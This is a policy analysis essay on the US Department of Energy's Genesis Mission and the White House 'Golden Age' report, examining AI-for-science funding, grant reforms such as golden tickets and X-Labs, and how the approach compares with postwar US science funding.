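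Their argument depends on how well AI can do the slow parts of research. If AI can check papers as well as write them, it could ease the bottleneck too. Their case is stronger that this won't happen automatically, because universities and funders mostly reward scientists for publishing.

Kratsios cites their essay and accepts much of its argument. He writes that even if every scientist benefits from AI, "it does not follow that science as a whole will advance". He compares the danger to a century of putting out small forest fires, which let dead wood build up and made later fires far worse. AI research is already under some strain. Submissions to one leading conference rose by about 60 percent in 2025, and its reviewers had to deal with nonsensical papers written by AI.

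He proposes automated verification. He calls the Genesis Mission a "science generator" and says the country also needs "a verifier equal in rigor and scale". AI agents would read a new paper, rebuild the software it used, rerun the analysis and compare the results with the published ones. The government would set standards for sharing data and code so that the agents could do this cheaply for every paper.

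Mathematics is the best case for this approach because a computer can check every step of a proof once someone has translated it into code. The translation used to be very slow. More than 20 people spent 18 months translating a proof of the prime number theorem and got stuck. In September 2025, a startup using AI finished it in three weeks.

Laboratory science is harder to verify. Rerunning the code can catch a calculation error or a missing data file, but not a contaminated sample, because the contaminated data will give the same answer every time. Someone has to repeat the experiment to catch that, which costs money and takes laboratory time. Automated checking also does little to keep research from narrowing to fewer topics, since a thousand correct papers on the same topic would all pass.

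Duraisamy, too, thinks trust is a bigger challenge for the mission than speed. He writes that proper validation takes years of sustained effort, and that AI might complicate it. He also reports complaints that researchers commonly take a shortcut by training a model on 80 percent of a dataset, testing it on the other 20 percent and publishing the high score. The test data often resemble the training data, so a good score may be weak evidence that the model can discover anything. A better test is to have the model propose a new hypothesis and check it in the laboratory.

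### Too early for results

DOE has published few scientific results from the mission. The best examples are the faster accelerator model at SLAC and the two terbium-capturing molecules at Brookhaven, and neither shows that a whole field has sped up. In its anniversary fact sheet, DOE describes its example projects in the future tense. One of them, GridFM 2.0, "will" simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The benefit would depend on whether grid planners use the simulations to build better or cheaper lines.

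Even a nine-month Phase I project that began on July 22, the day DOE announced its first teams, would not finish until late April 2027, so the lack of results is not evidence of failure.

### The famous proofs came from companies

The most striking scientific results from AI in 2026 came from outside the Genesis Mission. *AI for Science Essay*, a set of slides by the French computer scientist Jeannot, includes an example from earlier in the year, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bigger results followed in October. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computing. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published the same month, presents a proof by an internal Anthropic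 model that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

The White House compares the program to the Manhattan Project, but the government does not own the most important technology. Kratsios acknowledges that the strongest AI is concentrated in private laboratories, which have computers that cost billions of dollars and pay salaries that universities cannot match. IFP says startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have also raised large sums for automated laboratories, a field that the national laboratories pioneered in materials science. It advises DOE to think carefully before building any model that a company could build better.

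But AI companies need public laboratories least in mathematics, because a proof requires no samples, furnaces or particle beams, and a computer can check it. The autumn proofs show that AI can do original reasoning at the highest level, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly it can produce a fusion plant or a new magnet.

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better guide to what a public program can add. Two of the company's scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The company trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, which began at Brookhaven and now holds the work of more than 60,000 experimental scientists. It could also test the system fairly in a regular competition where teams predict protein structures that the organizers have not yet made public. Garimella and colleagues want DOE to create similar tests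 for other parts of biology. Such data and tests would be useful whichever company has the best model.

The companies' lead also makes the doubling target harder to interpret. Scientists everywhere can buy the commercial models, so American research could become twice as productive by 2035 without the Genesis Mission contributing much. DOE could roughly estimate its contribution by tracking the applicants it turned down. It rejected more than 4,700 proposals in July, and some of them must have come very close to winning. If the winners are no further ahead than those teams after a few years, the mission probably made little difference to them.

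## What would the White House report change about research grants?

The Golden Age report would keep the ordinary university grant but move money into other ways of paying for research. Kratsios wants longer grants for individual scientists, quicker grants for early ideas, more freedom for individual reviewers and officials, and new kinds of research organization. Most of this is advice. The firmest requirement in the FY 2028 memo is that the largest science agencies send the White House their plans, which they do not appear to have published. Kratsios presents the Genesis Mission as a way to put the reforms into practice, but DOE chose the mission's first projects mostly without using them.

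### Longer grants for individual scientists

NIH's standard grant, the R01, typically pays about $250,000 a year for a project the scientist has described in advance. Kratsios thinks grants like this push scientists toward safe projects, because researchers soon need results to win their next grant. The memo asks for more grants that last "ideally" five years or more, with all the money set aside in the first year. The agency would still review progress and could take the money back.

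The best evidence for this idea comes from a 2011 paper by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. *Incentives and Creativity* compared 73 scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. Hughes, a private funder, reviewed its scientists about every five years and tolerated early failure. Its scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more flops, as you would expect from people taking bigger risks.

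However, the institute did not pick its scientists at random. Azoulay and his colleagues adjusted for past achievements, but the institute may simply have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them a lot of money, and by Kratsios's figures it now pays about $10 million over seven years, nearly six times as much per year as an R01. An agency that copied the length of the grants but not their size might get a much smaller benefit. Kratsios adds that a similar NIH program, the Director's Pioneer Award, "shows comparable results", but his source is an article co-written by Francis Collins, who ran NIH at the time.

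Long grants could also work against Kratsios's aim of reducing what he calls an "incumbency tax" on young scientists. He notes that the average age of NIH's lead investigators rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. He also cites research showing that when a star biomedical scientist dies unexpectedly, outsiders move into the field and write papers that tend to be highly cited. But the Hughes program he admires is for mid-career and senior faculty. If agencies give long grants mainly to people with proven records, they will help the incumbents.

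For younger scientists he prefers portable fellowships, such as NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays a doctoral student for three years at any university the student chooses. He says its results "speak for themselves", because more than 40 former fellows have won Nobel Prizes. That is weak evidence because NSF has been picking some of the country's best students since 1952, and many of them would have done well without the fellowship.

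On a fixed budget, switching to upfront payment temporarily reduces the number of new grants an agency can start, which the memo does not discuss. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year for five-year grants of $200,000 a year. If it pays them year by year, it can support 500 scientists at once and start 100 new grants a year. If it switches to paying each new grant's full $1 million at the start, it still owes $80 million that year on the 400 grants already running, so it can start only 20. It would not get back to 100 until the fifth year. This happened at NIH in 2025, when it paid for many more grants upfront and made fewer new awards. The memo offers no extra money for the transition.

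### Can reviewers recognize the best ideas?

Kratsios accepts that peer review can tell good science from bad, but he complains that it "struggles to distinguish the exceptional from the merely good" and that panels tend to fund whatever nobody dislikes.

His account leaves out one of the best-known studies in peer review's favor. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Better review scores predicted better results even after the study accounted for the scientists' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding famous names. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers.

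Li and Agha could not see what the rejected proposals would have produced, though, and later work suggests that reviewers are much worse at ranking the strongest proposals. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed only the grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that the scores barely predicted which would be most productive. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications, all of which NIH eventually funded, and found essentially no agreement among reviewers of the same application. These findings support Kratsios, because an agency that can fund only one proposal in ten has to choose among proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank.

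There is also evidence that reviewers penalize risk. In his response to the Golden Age report, Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, cites a 2025 study of more than 100,000 NIH grants by Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt. They found that scientists who had done riskier work were less likely to get their grants renewed.

**Golden tickets** are Kratsios's main remedy. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10. The first gets 7 from everyone. The second gets 10, 10, 4, 3 and 3, for an average of 6. A panel that ranks by average would choose the first. A reviewer who gave the second a 10 could use a golden ticket to get it funded anyway.

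The Villum Foundation in Denmark already gives reviewers golden tickets, and it hides applicants' names from them. Otherwise, a reviewer could use a ticket to fund a friend. The memo does not call for anonymous applications, though it directs agencies to enforce their conflict-of-interest rules. It describes ticket holders as "agency technical reviewers" who would "recommend" a proposal, so an official could still turn it down.

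Golden tickets are a plausible idea and would be cheap to test, but there is little evidence that they lead to better science. Kratsios's source for the Danish program is a news article in *Nature*, and he gives no source for his claim that tickets attract better reviewers.

**Lotteries** have had more trials. Usually, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The British Academy has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. This saves reviewers from arguing over tiny differences and makes the funding easy to evaluate, because winners and losers in the draw differ only by chance. It is harder to show that lotteries produce better research. Kratsios mentions British experiments with partly random awards, but the memo does not list lotteries among the methods that agencies should consider.

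### Fast grants, regranting and prizes

Kratsios says a scientist who applies to NIH in February will be lucky to get an answer by the end of the year. He wants "fast grants" for early experiments and urgent work. The memo suggests an application of a few pages and a decision in under a month. NSF already has two programs like this, but Kratsios says the agency underuses them and often runs behind schedule.

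His model is Fast Grants, a private American program that made decisions in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to write. He says the speed caused no significant loss of quality. One of his two sources is an essay by the program's founders. The program also began by funding COVID-19 research, at a time when many scientists were eager to drop other work. Fast review is still a sensible risk for small grants, since a bad decision costs little.

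**Regranting** means giving a scientist a small budget to pass on to others. A chemist might hear about a promising experiment at a conference and fund it the next week, long before a panel could approve it. But scientists may favor people they already know. Kratsios suggests barring them from funding anyone at their own institution, but that would not stop two friends at different universities from funding each other.

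Kratsios also mentions **quadratic funding**, which favors proposals with many supporters. In the standard formula, the total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Someone with $100 could therefore cheat by handing $1 to each of 99 friends and having everyone donate. Kratsios says quadratic funding has shown promise in open-source software but has not yet been tested for science.

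**Prizes** pay for a result, regardless of how a team achieves it. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used one to speed up work on self-driving cars. Under the memo, prizes should attract at least $3 of private money for every federal dollar. An advance market commitment is a related method in which the government promises to buy something that does not exist yet. Kratsios acknowledges that neither suits open-ended research, because the government has to know what it wants. Teams competing for prizes also have to pay for their work before they can win, which favors those with rich backers.

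### X-Labs and powerful program managers

Some research is too big for a professor with a few students and too far from a product for a company. Kratsios's example is mapping all the wiring in a mammal's brain, which would take engineers, expensive equipment and years of steady work. He thinks there is a large gap for projects that cost tens of millions of dollars, employ 10 to 100 people and last about five years.

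In May 2026, NSF announced X-Labs, a program for such teams. An X-Lab is an independent organization with full-time staff, and NSF pays it as it reaches agreed milestones. It should close when it finishes its job. The name comes from a 2025 proposal by Caleb Watney of the think tank IFP.

X-Labs don't fit well with the slogan about putting the individual scientist first, because their staff work on a shared goal and cannot simply follow their curiosity. X-Labs also close on schedule, which is a drawback for projects that need long-term upkeep. The Protein Data Bank, which Kratsios praises, became so useful because people maintained it for decades. An X-Lab that built a similar archive would need to find someone else to run it after the lab closed.

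His comparison of institutions doesn't help much in judging whether the new ones will work, because existing organizations will always look worse than ones that nobody has built yet. A chart in the Golden Age report rates universities, company laboratories and federal laboratories on seven kinds of research, and all three have weaknesses. For new institutions, the entry in all seven rows is "By design."

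Kratsios also wants more agencies to work like DARPA, where a program manager chooses a problem, assembles teams and can fund a project that a panel would reject. Congress has already created similar agencies for energy and health. At other agencies, he would recruit better program officers for short periods and let them shape whole fields.

House Democrats asked Kratsios in July whether changes to grant review would increase political influence over funding, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. He replied that traditional peer review can discourage ambitious proposals, which may be true but doesn't answer the question. His report gives a better answer, saying that elected officials should set priorities while scientists remain free to design and carry out the research.

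Whether scientists believe him will depend on what else the administration does. Clancy (2026), in *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?*, quotes the editor Ari Schulman, who sees two stories in Trump's science policy. One is "practically a love letter to science", with less paperwork and more help for young researchers. The other is a crackdown on elite universities and diversity programs. The administration could use golden tickets or powerful program managers to pursue either one.

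### Overhead and paperwork

Kratsios wants to "rein in" indirect costs and spend the savings on scientific infrastructure. He writes that universities with NIH grants receive, on average, more than 40 percent on top of direct costs, but often accept 10 to 15 percent from private funders. At a 40 percent rate, about 29 cents of every grant dollar goes to indirect costs.

Universities answer that the comparison is unfair, because private funders often let them charge items such as building space directly to a project. They also say they lose money on private grants and can afford those losses only because the government pays more. Kratsios accepts that some of the money pays for buildings and equipment scientists need, but he does not estimate how much is waste.

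Federal rules also create part of the overhead. By Kratsios's count, the government added at least 270 requirements to research grants between 1991 and January 2025, and universities hire people to comply with them. Removing rules first would make it easier to cut overhead without hurting laboratories.

He overstates how much time paperwork takes. In the summary, he says administrative burdens weigh scientists down for "nearly half their working hours". But the survey he later cites found that scientists spend nearly half of their *federally funded research time* on administrative work. Most professors also teach and do other work, so paperwork takes up a smaller share of their total hours.

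### Testing how to fund science

Many of these ideas might fail, and the best part of the plan is that Kratsios wants agencies to test them. Each would have a metascience unit that reports directly to the agency's head. NIH, for example, could randomly assign some review panels to use golden tickets, then compare the projects they chose with those chosen by ordinary panels. IFP gives almost the same example in its recommendations, which call for 5 to 10 researchers in each unit.

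The units would need to persuade busy program managers to take part. Kratsios suggests giving each unit a budget that it can share with managers who join an experiment. He warns that the units will otherwise just produce reports.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, supports the idea but shares the same concern. FAS's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* says NSF included metascience units in its fiscal 2027 budget request, but warns that questions about their authority, funding and staffing could threaten them. It suggests choosing one agency as a testbed, where officials could try new methods without risking a core mission.

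A panel can use its first golden ticket next spring, but it may take five years or more to see whether the project mattered. Agencies will be tempted to judge these experiments by early citations, which could miss the slow, unusual work that golden tickets are supposed to help.

### What the memo requires

OSTP and OMB send agencies a joint memo on research priorities every year, as COSSA's *White House Issues 'Golden Age of Science' Report and 2028 Research Priorities* notes. This year's memo has two parts. The first covers what to fund, and agencies respond to it through their normal 2028 budget requests. The 90-day deadline applies to the second part, which covers how to fund research.

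Kratsios and Vought chose their verbs carefully:

| Subject | Wording | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Action plans | "shall submit" | Agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority |
| Longer grants | "should develop proposals" | Ideally five years or more, paid upfront |
| Prizes | "should expand" | At least $3 of private money per federal dollar |
| Fast grants | "should consider" | A few pages, with a decision in under a month |
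| X-Labs and similar models | "should consider" | For gaps that existing institutions don't fill |
| Golden tickets and regranting | "could include, as appropriate" | Options to study and test |
| Metascience | "should assess whether to establish" | The next paragraph says "should establish" |
| Indirect costs | Not mentioned | |

An agency must therefore submit a plan but does not have to adopt golden tickets. The plan must list specific actions, dates and responsible offices for each of the memo's four "priority practices": new funding methods, training, self-evaluation, and closer ties with industry and regional economies. These requirements are easy to meet, because the memo's examples of an action include "statements to the research community".

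One of the two budget years the plans cover, fiscal 2026, ended on September 30, nearly three weeks before they were due.

The first part of the memo, which could matter more in the long run, asks agencies to spend a larger share of their research money on "foundational research" instead of later development. This includes both curiosity-driven work and basic work with a practical use in mind. The memo also asks any agency that wants to significantly expand later-stage development to explain why companies wouldn't pay for it.

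The memo especially favors physics, chemistry, materials, computer science and engineering, because these fields have shrunk as a share of federal research. If budgets don't grow, the money for them will most likely come from medicine, since Kratsios and Vought complain that much of the recent growth in civilian research went to the life sciences. They tell agencies to favor basic biology over the broader life sciences.

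A larger share for foundational research doesn't guarantee it more money. If an agency raises that share from 40 to 45 percent while its total budget falls from $100 million to $85 million, foundational research drops from $40 million to about $38 million. This could easily happen, because Kratsios told Congress that total research funding would fall in 2027.

### What have the agencies done?

Agencies had to send their plans to Kratsios and Vought, but the memo did not require them to publish anything. The White House science office listed medals, speeches and an agreement with Finland among its October news, but no action plans.

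The agencies could have been more open. When OSTP asked for plans on research standards for an earlier executive order, NASA, NSF, NIH and DOE all released theirs, AIP reported. The new plans may resemble those earlier ones, which Maryam Zaringhalam, a former OSTP official, said largely reflected work the agencies had been doing throughout their existence.

The closest thing to a public plan comes from NSF. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, set out the agency's response on September 10, more than five weeks before the deadline. He had first meant it as a message to staff. It adopts much of Kratsios's list:

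- Scientists can request five years or more in the $1.5 billion of basic research funding that NSF opened to proposals in August. Stone does not say that NSF will pay for these grants upfront.
- NSF will expand short grants with applications of only a few pages.
- It will try golden tickets, and "distributed review", in which applicants typically review one another's proposals.
- It will announce a series of research challenges. NSF will set the goal but "never the method".

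Stone is more cautious than Kratsios about changing peer review, which Stone says "remains the gold standard". He also writes that new organizations like X-Labs will complement universities, not replace them. So NSF seems to be adding options alongside its usual grants. Its technology directorate was already piloting golden tickets when the Golden Age report came out.

DOE's own golden-ticket pilot began on October 8, the day of a White House science summit where officials announced $6 billion in initiatives. The White House titled its announcement *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Kratsios went further, calling it the "most transformative day for the American scientific enterprise" since the reorganization after the Second World War, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026).

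Little of that money is clearly meant to change how grants work. More than half is the companies' $2.4 billion in contributions to the Genesis Mission and $1 billion for scientific computing and training in Georgia. AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026) lists experiments with funding and peer review among the rest.

### Does the Genesis Mission follow the report?

Kratsios writes that the mission is meant to "operationalize the reforms" throughout his report. DOE's first competition used some of them:

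| Reform | The 278 projects DOE chose in July |
|---|---|
| Grants of five years or more | Nine months or three years |
| All the money upfront | Funding in later years depends on Congress |
| Decisions in under a month | About 12 weeks after the six-week window for Phase I |
| Money for individuals, not projects | Money for team projects |
| More help for young scientists | Postdoctoral fellows on fixed terms could not lead |
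| Golden tickets | Pilot began in October |
| New kinds of research organization | Universities and national laboratories lead 92 percent |
| Flexible agreements | Yes, for winners outside the national laboratories |
| Private cost share | Yes, from companies |

DOE wrote the rules in March, four months before the report came out, so it could hardly have followed all of the report's advice. But Kratsios already led the mission overall, and he still described it as an example of his reforms.

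DOE's program comes closest to what he says about national goals. DOE chose the problems, required mixed teams and will drop most Phase I projects, much as DARPA might, though it also used ordinary expert reviewers. The program does least for his first goal, freeing individual scientists to follow their own ideas, because a chemist with an unusual idea outside DOE's 21 topics could not apply.

One later program comes closer to funding people. On October 8, DOE announced a $100 million Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship for students who will finish a doctorate in four years, AIP reported. DOE's next competition will be a fairer test, because the department can consult the report when it writes the rules.

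## How far does the Genesis model depart from the postwar one?

The Genesis Mission differs greatly from an ordinary university grant, but it has a lot in common with the way DOE and the military have paid for research since the 1940s. Its clearest break with both is its dependence on AI models owned by private companies. The verdicts in this table compare it with the whole postwar system, which always included national laboratories and military contracts as well as grants.

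| | Ordinary university grant | Genesis Mission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The scientist | Agencies choose the challenges, and teams choose the method | Shift |
| Who does the work | A professor's group | Teams from universities, national laboratories and companies | Continuity |
| Who owns the tools and data | Mostly the university, or the government at shared facilities | The government owns the laboratories and much of the data, but companies own the strongest models | Break |
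| Who pays | The government | The government, with contributions from companies | Shift |
| What counts as success | New knowledge | A measurable advantage from using AI | Shift |

### One battery, two ways to pay for it

Suppose a university chemist wants to improve sodium batteries, which could be cheaper than lithium ones. In her most promising material, the layers crack as sodium moves in and out. This example applies the real Genesis rules to an invented chemist and invented results.

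She could ask NSF for $450,000 over three years to find out why the layers crack. By Kratsios's estimate, a young scientist spends two to four months on a proposal like this. Other chemists like the proposal, and NSF funds it. In the second year, her students discover that traces of water cause the cracking, so she drops her original plan and studies the water. She publishes the result, and her university patents a way to keep the material dry. But she has tested it only in coin-sized cells, and no company has tried to manufacture it. Kratsios worries about this gap, pointing out that the United States pioneered lithium-ion batteries but Asian firms now dominate the supply chains.

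To apply to Genesis, she first has to match her idea to a topic on DOE's list. The call had 21 topics and roughly 99 narrower focus areas, according to Mississippi State University's applicant guide, *Genesis Mission*. One challenge listed in Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality", seems to fit. But DOE won't tell applicants in advance whether an idea fits. Her university can also lead only one application in each focus area, so she may have to beat a colleague before DOE sees her proposal.

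She recruits a battery company and a national laboratory with a powerful X-ray source. The team asks for $750,000 for nine months. If the company receives $120,000 of that, it must add at least $30,000 of its own.

Her question also has to change. DOE is paying her to find out whether AI can discover better materials faster than her usual methods, so she first has to measure how well those methods work. Suppose they produce one good compound in every 60 she makes, and an AI model raises that to three in 60. With numbers this small, the threefold gain could easily be luck. DOE reviews the project after six months, but allows up to three more if experiments run late. If a student notices the water problem, the team may not have time to pursue it.

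If the project reaches Phase II, DOE allows its team to merge with others and drop members. Phase II teams don't have to include a university, so the chemist who had the idea is the only partner the team could drop.

The Genesis team would be much more likely to make a battery that a factory can produce. The team could also help other battery researchers, because the Department of Energy may add successful models and methods to the American Science Cloud. The ordinary grant gave her more freedom to follow the water. She could use one and then the other, and many Genesis teams will probably start from something a scientist learned on an ordinary grant.

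### Choosing the questions

Kratsios wants the government to "set clear scientific goals". He argues that the greatest technical achievements of the last century happened because leaders "identified national priorities and marshaled the resources to accomplish them". This is true of the Apollo program but less true of the transistor, which he credits to a corporate laboratory.

The government also set research goals throughout the postwar period. Agencies with fixed missions, such as those for defense, energy and health, have always spent most of the federal research money, and they choose fields, and often specific problems, to suit their needs. Most of the budget never followed Bush's ideal of scientists working on subjects of their own choice.

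A single list of priorities now covers more fields of research than one did after the war. The Navy's postwar priorities did not apply to medical research at NIH, but the Genesis challenges cover veterans' health and telescopes as well as reactors. Kratsios told Congress in his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2026) that the mission will be the "central hub for the entire Federal government" in using AI for science. But each agency still controls its own budget, so DOE cannot force its priorities on the others.

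Cole Donovan, a former OSTP official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, thinks the list is already crowding out other work. He wrote in Tech Policy Press that scientists told him every project now has to be justified "under the Genesis rubric" to get funding. He doesn't name the scientists or say how many he asked, and "every" seems too strong, since DOE's call for proposals would take about 3.5 percent of its Office of Science's annual budget even if that office funded all of it. But DOE could influence scientists without moving much money, because a physicist who expects officials to favor AI will probably include some in her next proposal, whether or not it helps.

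### Doing the work

DOE relies on much the same institutions as before. Its laboratories are older than NSF, and the government has hired universities and companies to do research since 1940. Gil appeals to this history in his opening letter to DOE's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), from a university summit in February, where he writes that the department has a "rich legacy of successfully managing complex, large-scale projects".

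DOE requires these institutions to work together more than an ordinary grant does. Kratsios complains that NSF still gives most of its money to one kind of team, a university group led by a professor. But he acknowledges that mixed teams are an old idea. Bush described the wartime development of penicillin as a "coordinated attack on special problems", in which medical schools, universities and drug companies took part.

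Some critics think the administration's real purpose is to weaken universities. In Physics World's *Critics deride US administration’s ‘golden age of science’ report* (2026), the public policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy says Kratsios and Trump "want to destroy universities". Donovan also calls universities the target. Universities lead most of the first Genesis projects, so those projects are poor evidence for this view. The grant cancellations and budget proposals outside the mission are better evidence.

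### Owning the tools and data

After the war, universities bought most of their own instruments, often with grant money, and the government owned the big reactors and accelerators. Companies sold equipment to both, and DOE's purchases from Nvidia continue this pattern. In Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*, Ian Buck, a vice president, says the company has worked with the laboratories for 20 years. The Solstice supercomputer will have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, ten times as many as Equinox.

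Unlike a supercomputer's maker, the company that supplies a commercial AI model keeps control of it after DOE starts paying. The company can change the model, raise the price or withdraw it, and it usually doesn't let outside scientists inspect how the model works. Duraisamy, who attended the February summit, listed this dependence among the topics that stood out to him and wrote that relying on closed models would make it "structurally impossible" for scientists to reproduce and explain results. Scientists could instead download and keep an open-weight model, but he noted that the best of those came from China.

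In work like the battery project, if a closed model suggests a compound, another chemist can make and test it without the model, so "impossible" goes too far. The problem is worse when scientists have to trust the model's predictions, as they might when planning for a rare failure of the electric grid. If the company retires the model, nobody can rerun the prediction. DOE's plan to develop its own open models would help if they are good enough that scientists want to use them.

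DOE has some bargaining power because it has the data. Kratsios told Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, that one reason for launching Genesis was the "great deal of scientific data" at the national laboratories (Office of Rep. Matt Van Epps, *Rep. Van Epps Speaks at SST Budget Hearing*, 2026). Buck similarly says DOE brings the laboratories, scientists, data and national problems, while Nvidia brings algorithms and methods as well as chips. In the postwar system, the scientists usually supplied the methods.

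DOE's role as supplier to the other agencies is also partly new. The department has long let outside scientists use its machines, but other agencies are now planning parts of their own research around its platform. In this respect, Genesis is closer to Bush's plan for a single science agency than to the system Congress created, though the agencies' budgets remain separate.

### Paying for research

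Kratsios argues that the postwar pattern had already changed because companies now pay for most American research and development. They spend around $700 billion a year on it, more than three times as much as the government and higher education combined. Their share is about three-quarters, up from roughly 40 percent in the 1950s.

The government did not withdraw from funding R&D over this period. City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute think tank, reports that R&D spending grew twenty-one-fold after inflation from 1953 to 2024. Combined with Kratsios's shares, that figure implies that industry's spending grew about fortyfold and everyone else's about ninefold.

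Companies have mostly spent this money on developing products, so the $700 billion is weak evidence of who would pay a chemist to study cracks. Spending on basic research is a better test. Kratsios's charts show that companies now do almost as much basic research as universities, and pay for almost as much as the federal government. Bush thought companies would never pay for enough of it, so this is good evidence that part of his argument is out of date. But important research in company laboratories was part of the postwar system from the start. One of Kratsios's main examples, the transistor, came from Bell Labs in 1947, two years after Bush's report.

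It is also unclear how the government should respond to industry's growth. Kratsios wants it to work more closely with companies. Drew Endy of the Hoover Institution, a think tank, told a Senate committee on July 21 that the "public treasure" is best spent on foundational research, according to COSSA's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*. He argued that this research often needs long-term funding and that companies can then use the results. Bush made a similar case, and industry's growth arguably strengthens it, since companies that spend more on development have more use for basic discoveries. Kratsios and Vought accept part of this argument in the FY 2028 memo, which asks agencies to spend a larger share on foundational research.

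In one way, Genesis requires more of companies than Bush did during the war. OSRD reimbursed companies for their costs, including overhead, while DOE makes them pay at least a fifth of their own research costs. But the mission is too small to redirect much of industry's spending. Duraisamy reports that at the February summit, Purdue University's president promoted a tax credit for companies that pay for university research. The credit might move more money than the Genesis awards because any company could take part.

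### Judging success

A scientist with an ordinary grant succeeds by learning something new, even if it isn't what she proposed to study. A Phase I team has to give DOE a "quantitative assessment" of whether its use of AI could lead to a "transformative" advance. Milestones are not new at DOE, since its applied programs have always aimed for practical results, but judging projects in so many fields by how much they gain from AI is more unusual.

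Kratsios also expects the mission to improve AI itself. He told Congress that the challenges will "inspire and test new AI methods and architectures". A project could therefore fail to produce a better battery but still help a company improve its models. That may be a good use of public money, but it gives DOE a reason to choose problems that interest AI developers.

Duraisamy reports a worry at the summit that Genesis might double the output of research while destroying "the conditions that produce the 1% of work that actually matters". As an example of the kind of work at risk, Donovan cites research into how cells reproduce, which had no obvious product but led to bacteria that mass-produce human insulin. It is hard to see what the scientists could have measured after six months to show progress towards a medicine.

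By Kratsios's own, simpler test, American researchers should be free in ten years to pursue vital questions that they can't pursue today. Genesis could pass that test for a scientist who needs a supercomputer but fail it for one whose question isn't on the list.

### Closer to the war than to Bush's report

Genesis looks more like OSRD, the research office Bush ran during the war, than the agency he proposed for peacetime, although Kratsios told Congress that the country needs a "renewal of Bush's original intentions". Like OSRD in its weapons work, DOE picks the problems, leaves the method to the teams and uses short first awards to decide which projects to continue.

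Genesis compares less well with OSRD on feedback from customers. The military was waiting for OSRD's results and could test a new radar and say whether it worked, which gave the researchers quick and honest feedback. Some Genesis projects have a customer like this, such as a company that wants to build a reactor, but many don't.

OSRD also never asked researchers in radar, explosives and medicine to use the same technique. Gil argues that AI is much more than a technique. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarized his December 2025 House testimony, reports that speakers at the hearing repeatedly described AI as a "fundamental shift" in how people do science and engineering. If that is right, requiring AI may eventually seem as natural as requiring computers. For now, though, a team that proposed only a better microscope or ten years of careful measurements would have little chance,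 even in fields where that may be the best next step.

### What supporters and critics say

The City Journal essay is one of the clearest defenses of Kratsios's approach. Its author works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Kratsios was once a board member, and discloses the connection. The essay describes a tension between having research serve public missions and letting experts govern themselves, and says Kratsios wants to balance the two. It also argues that without reform, more money for existing institutions would only produce "more of the same".

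The public pays for this research, so its elected representatives should have some say in the goals. Senator Kilgore's allies made much the same argument in the 1940s, when they wanted the president to control the new science foundation. The two sides have largely switched positions since then. A Republican White House now wants to set the goals, while many of its critics on the left defend the independence of scientists.

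Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos that the administration is weakening scientists' independence "in favor of empowering political appointees". She also said that Kratsios's report has no protections for scientific integrity. The report's section on "gold standard science" is mainly about making results reproducible and sharing data, which would not stop an official from blocking a study for political reasons.

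Her objection fits the proposed new grant rules better than Genesis. Choosing a goal, such as a cheaper reactor, is very different from choosing which scientists get the money. Expert reviewers judged the first Genesis proposals, though a DOE official made the final decisions. That leaves some room for political influence, but DOE applicants have long faced similar arrangements.

Eos reports that Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, thinks the administration wants to turn science funding into a "venture capital model". Kratsios's language fits that description. He wants agencies to judge themselves as "capital allocators" and build their portfolios like "a serious investor". A venture capitalist expects most companies to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly, much as DOE expects to end most Phase I projects.

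But Kratsios also imagines a quantum researcher who starts a company, promises investors a particular design, and later finds a better one, but can't easily switch without losing their confidence. A scientist who has promised DOE a result in nine months could face the same problem.

Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom the administration removed from NSF's governing board, called the report a plan for faster commercialization that underinvests in basic research and people. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expects the administration to use it to justify further cuts. Both spoke to *Science*, and Eos repeated their comments. Stassun's criticism slightly underrates the FY 2028 memo's preference for foundational research, though budget cuts could cancel out the effect of that preference. Lane's prediction concerns how officials will use the report, so it can't be confirmed or ruled out from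 the text.

Donovan's most useful criticism is that the report's ideas are old. The government created its first advanced research projects agency, now DARPA, in 1958, and he sees little difference between the new X-Labs and existing research centers except that the X-Labs are newer. If he is right, the report departs less from the postwar model than the White House claims. Donovan thinks the real damage comes from canceled grants and new regulations, and he advises experts not to spend much time on the report.

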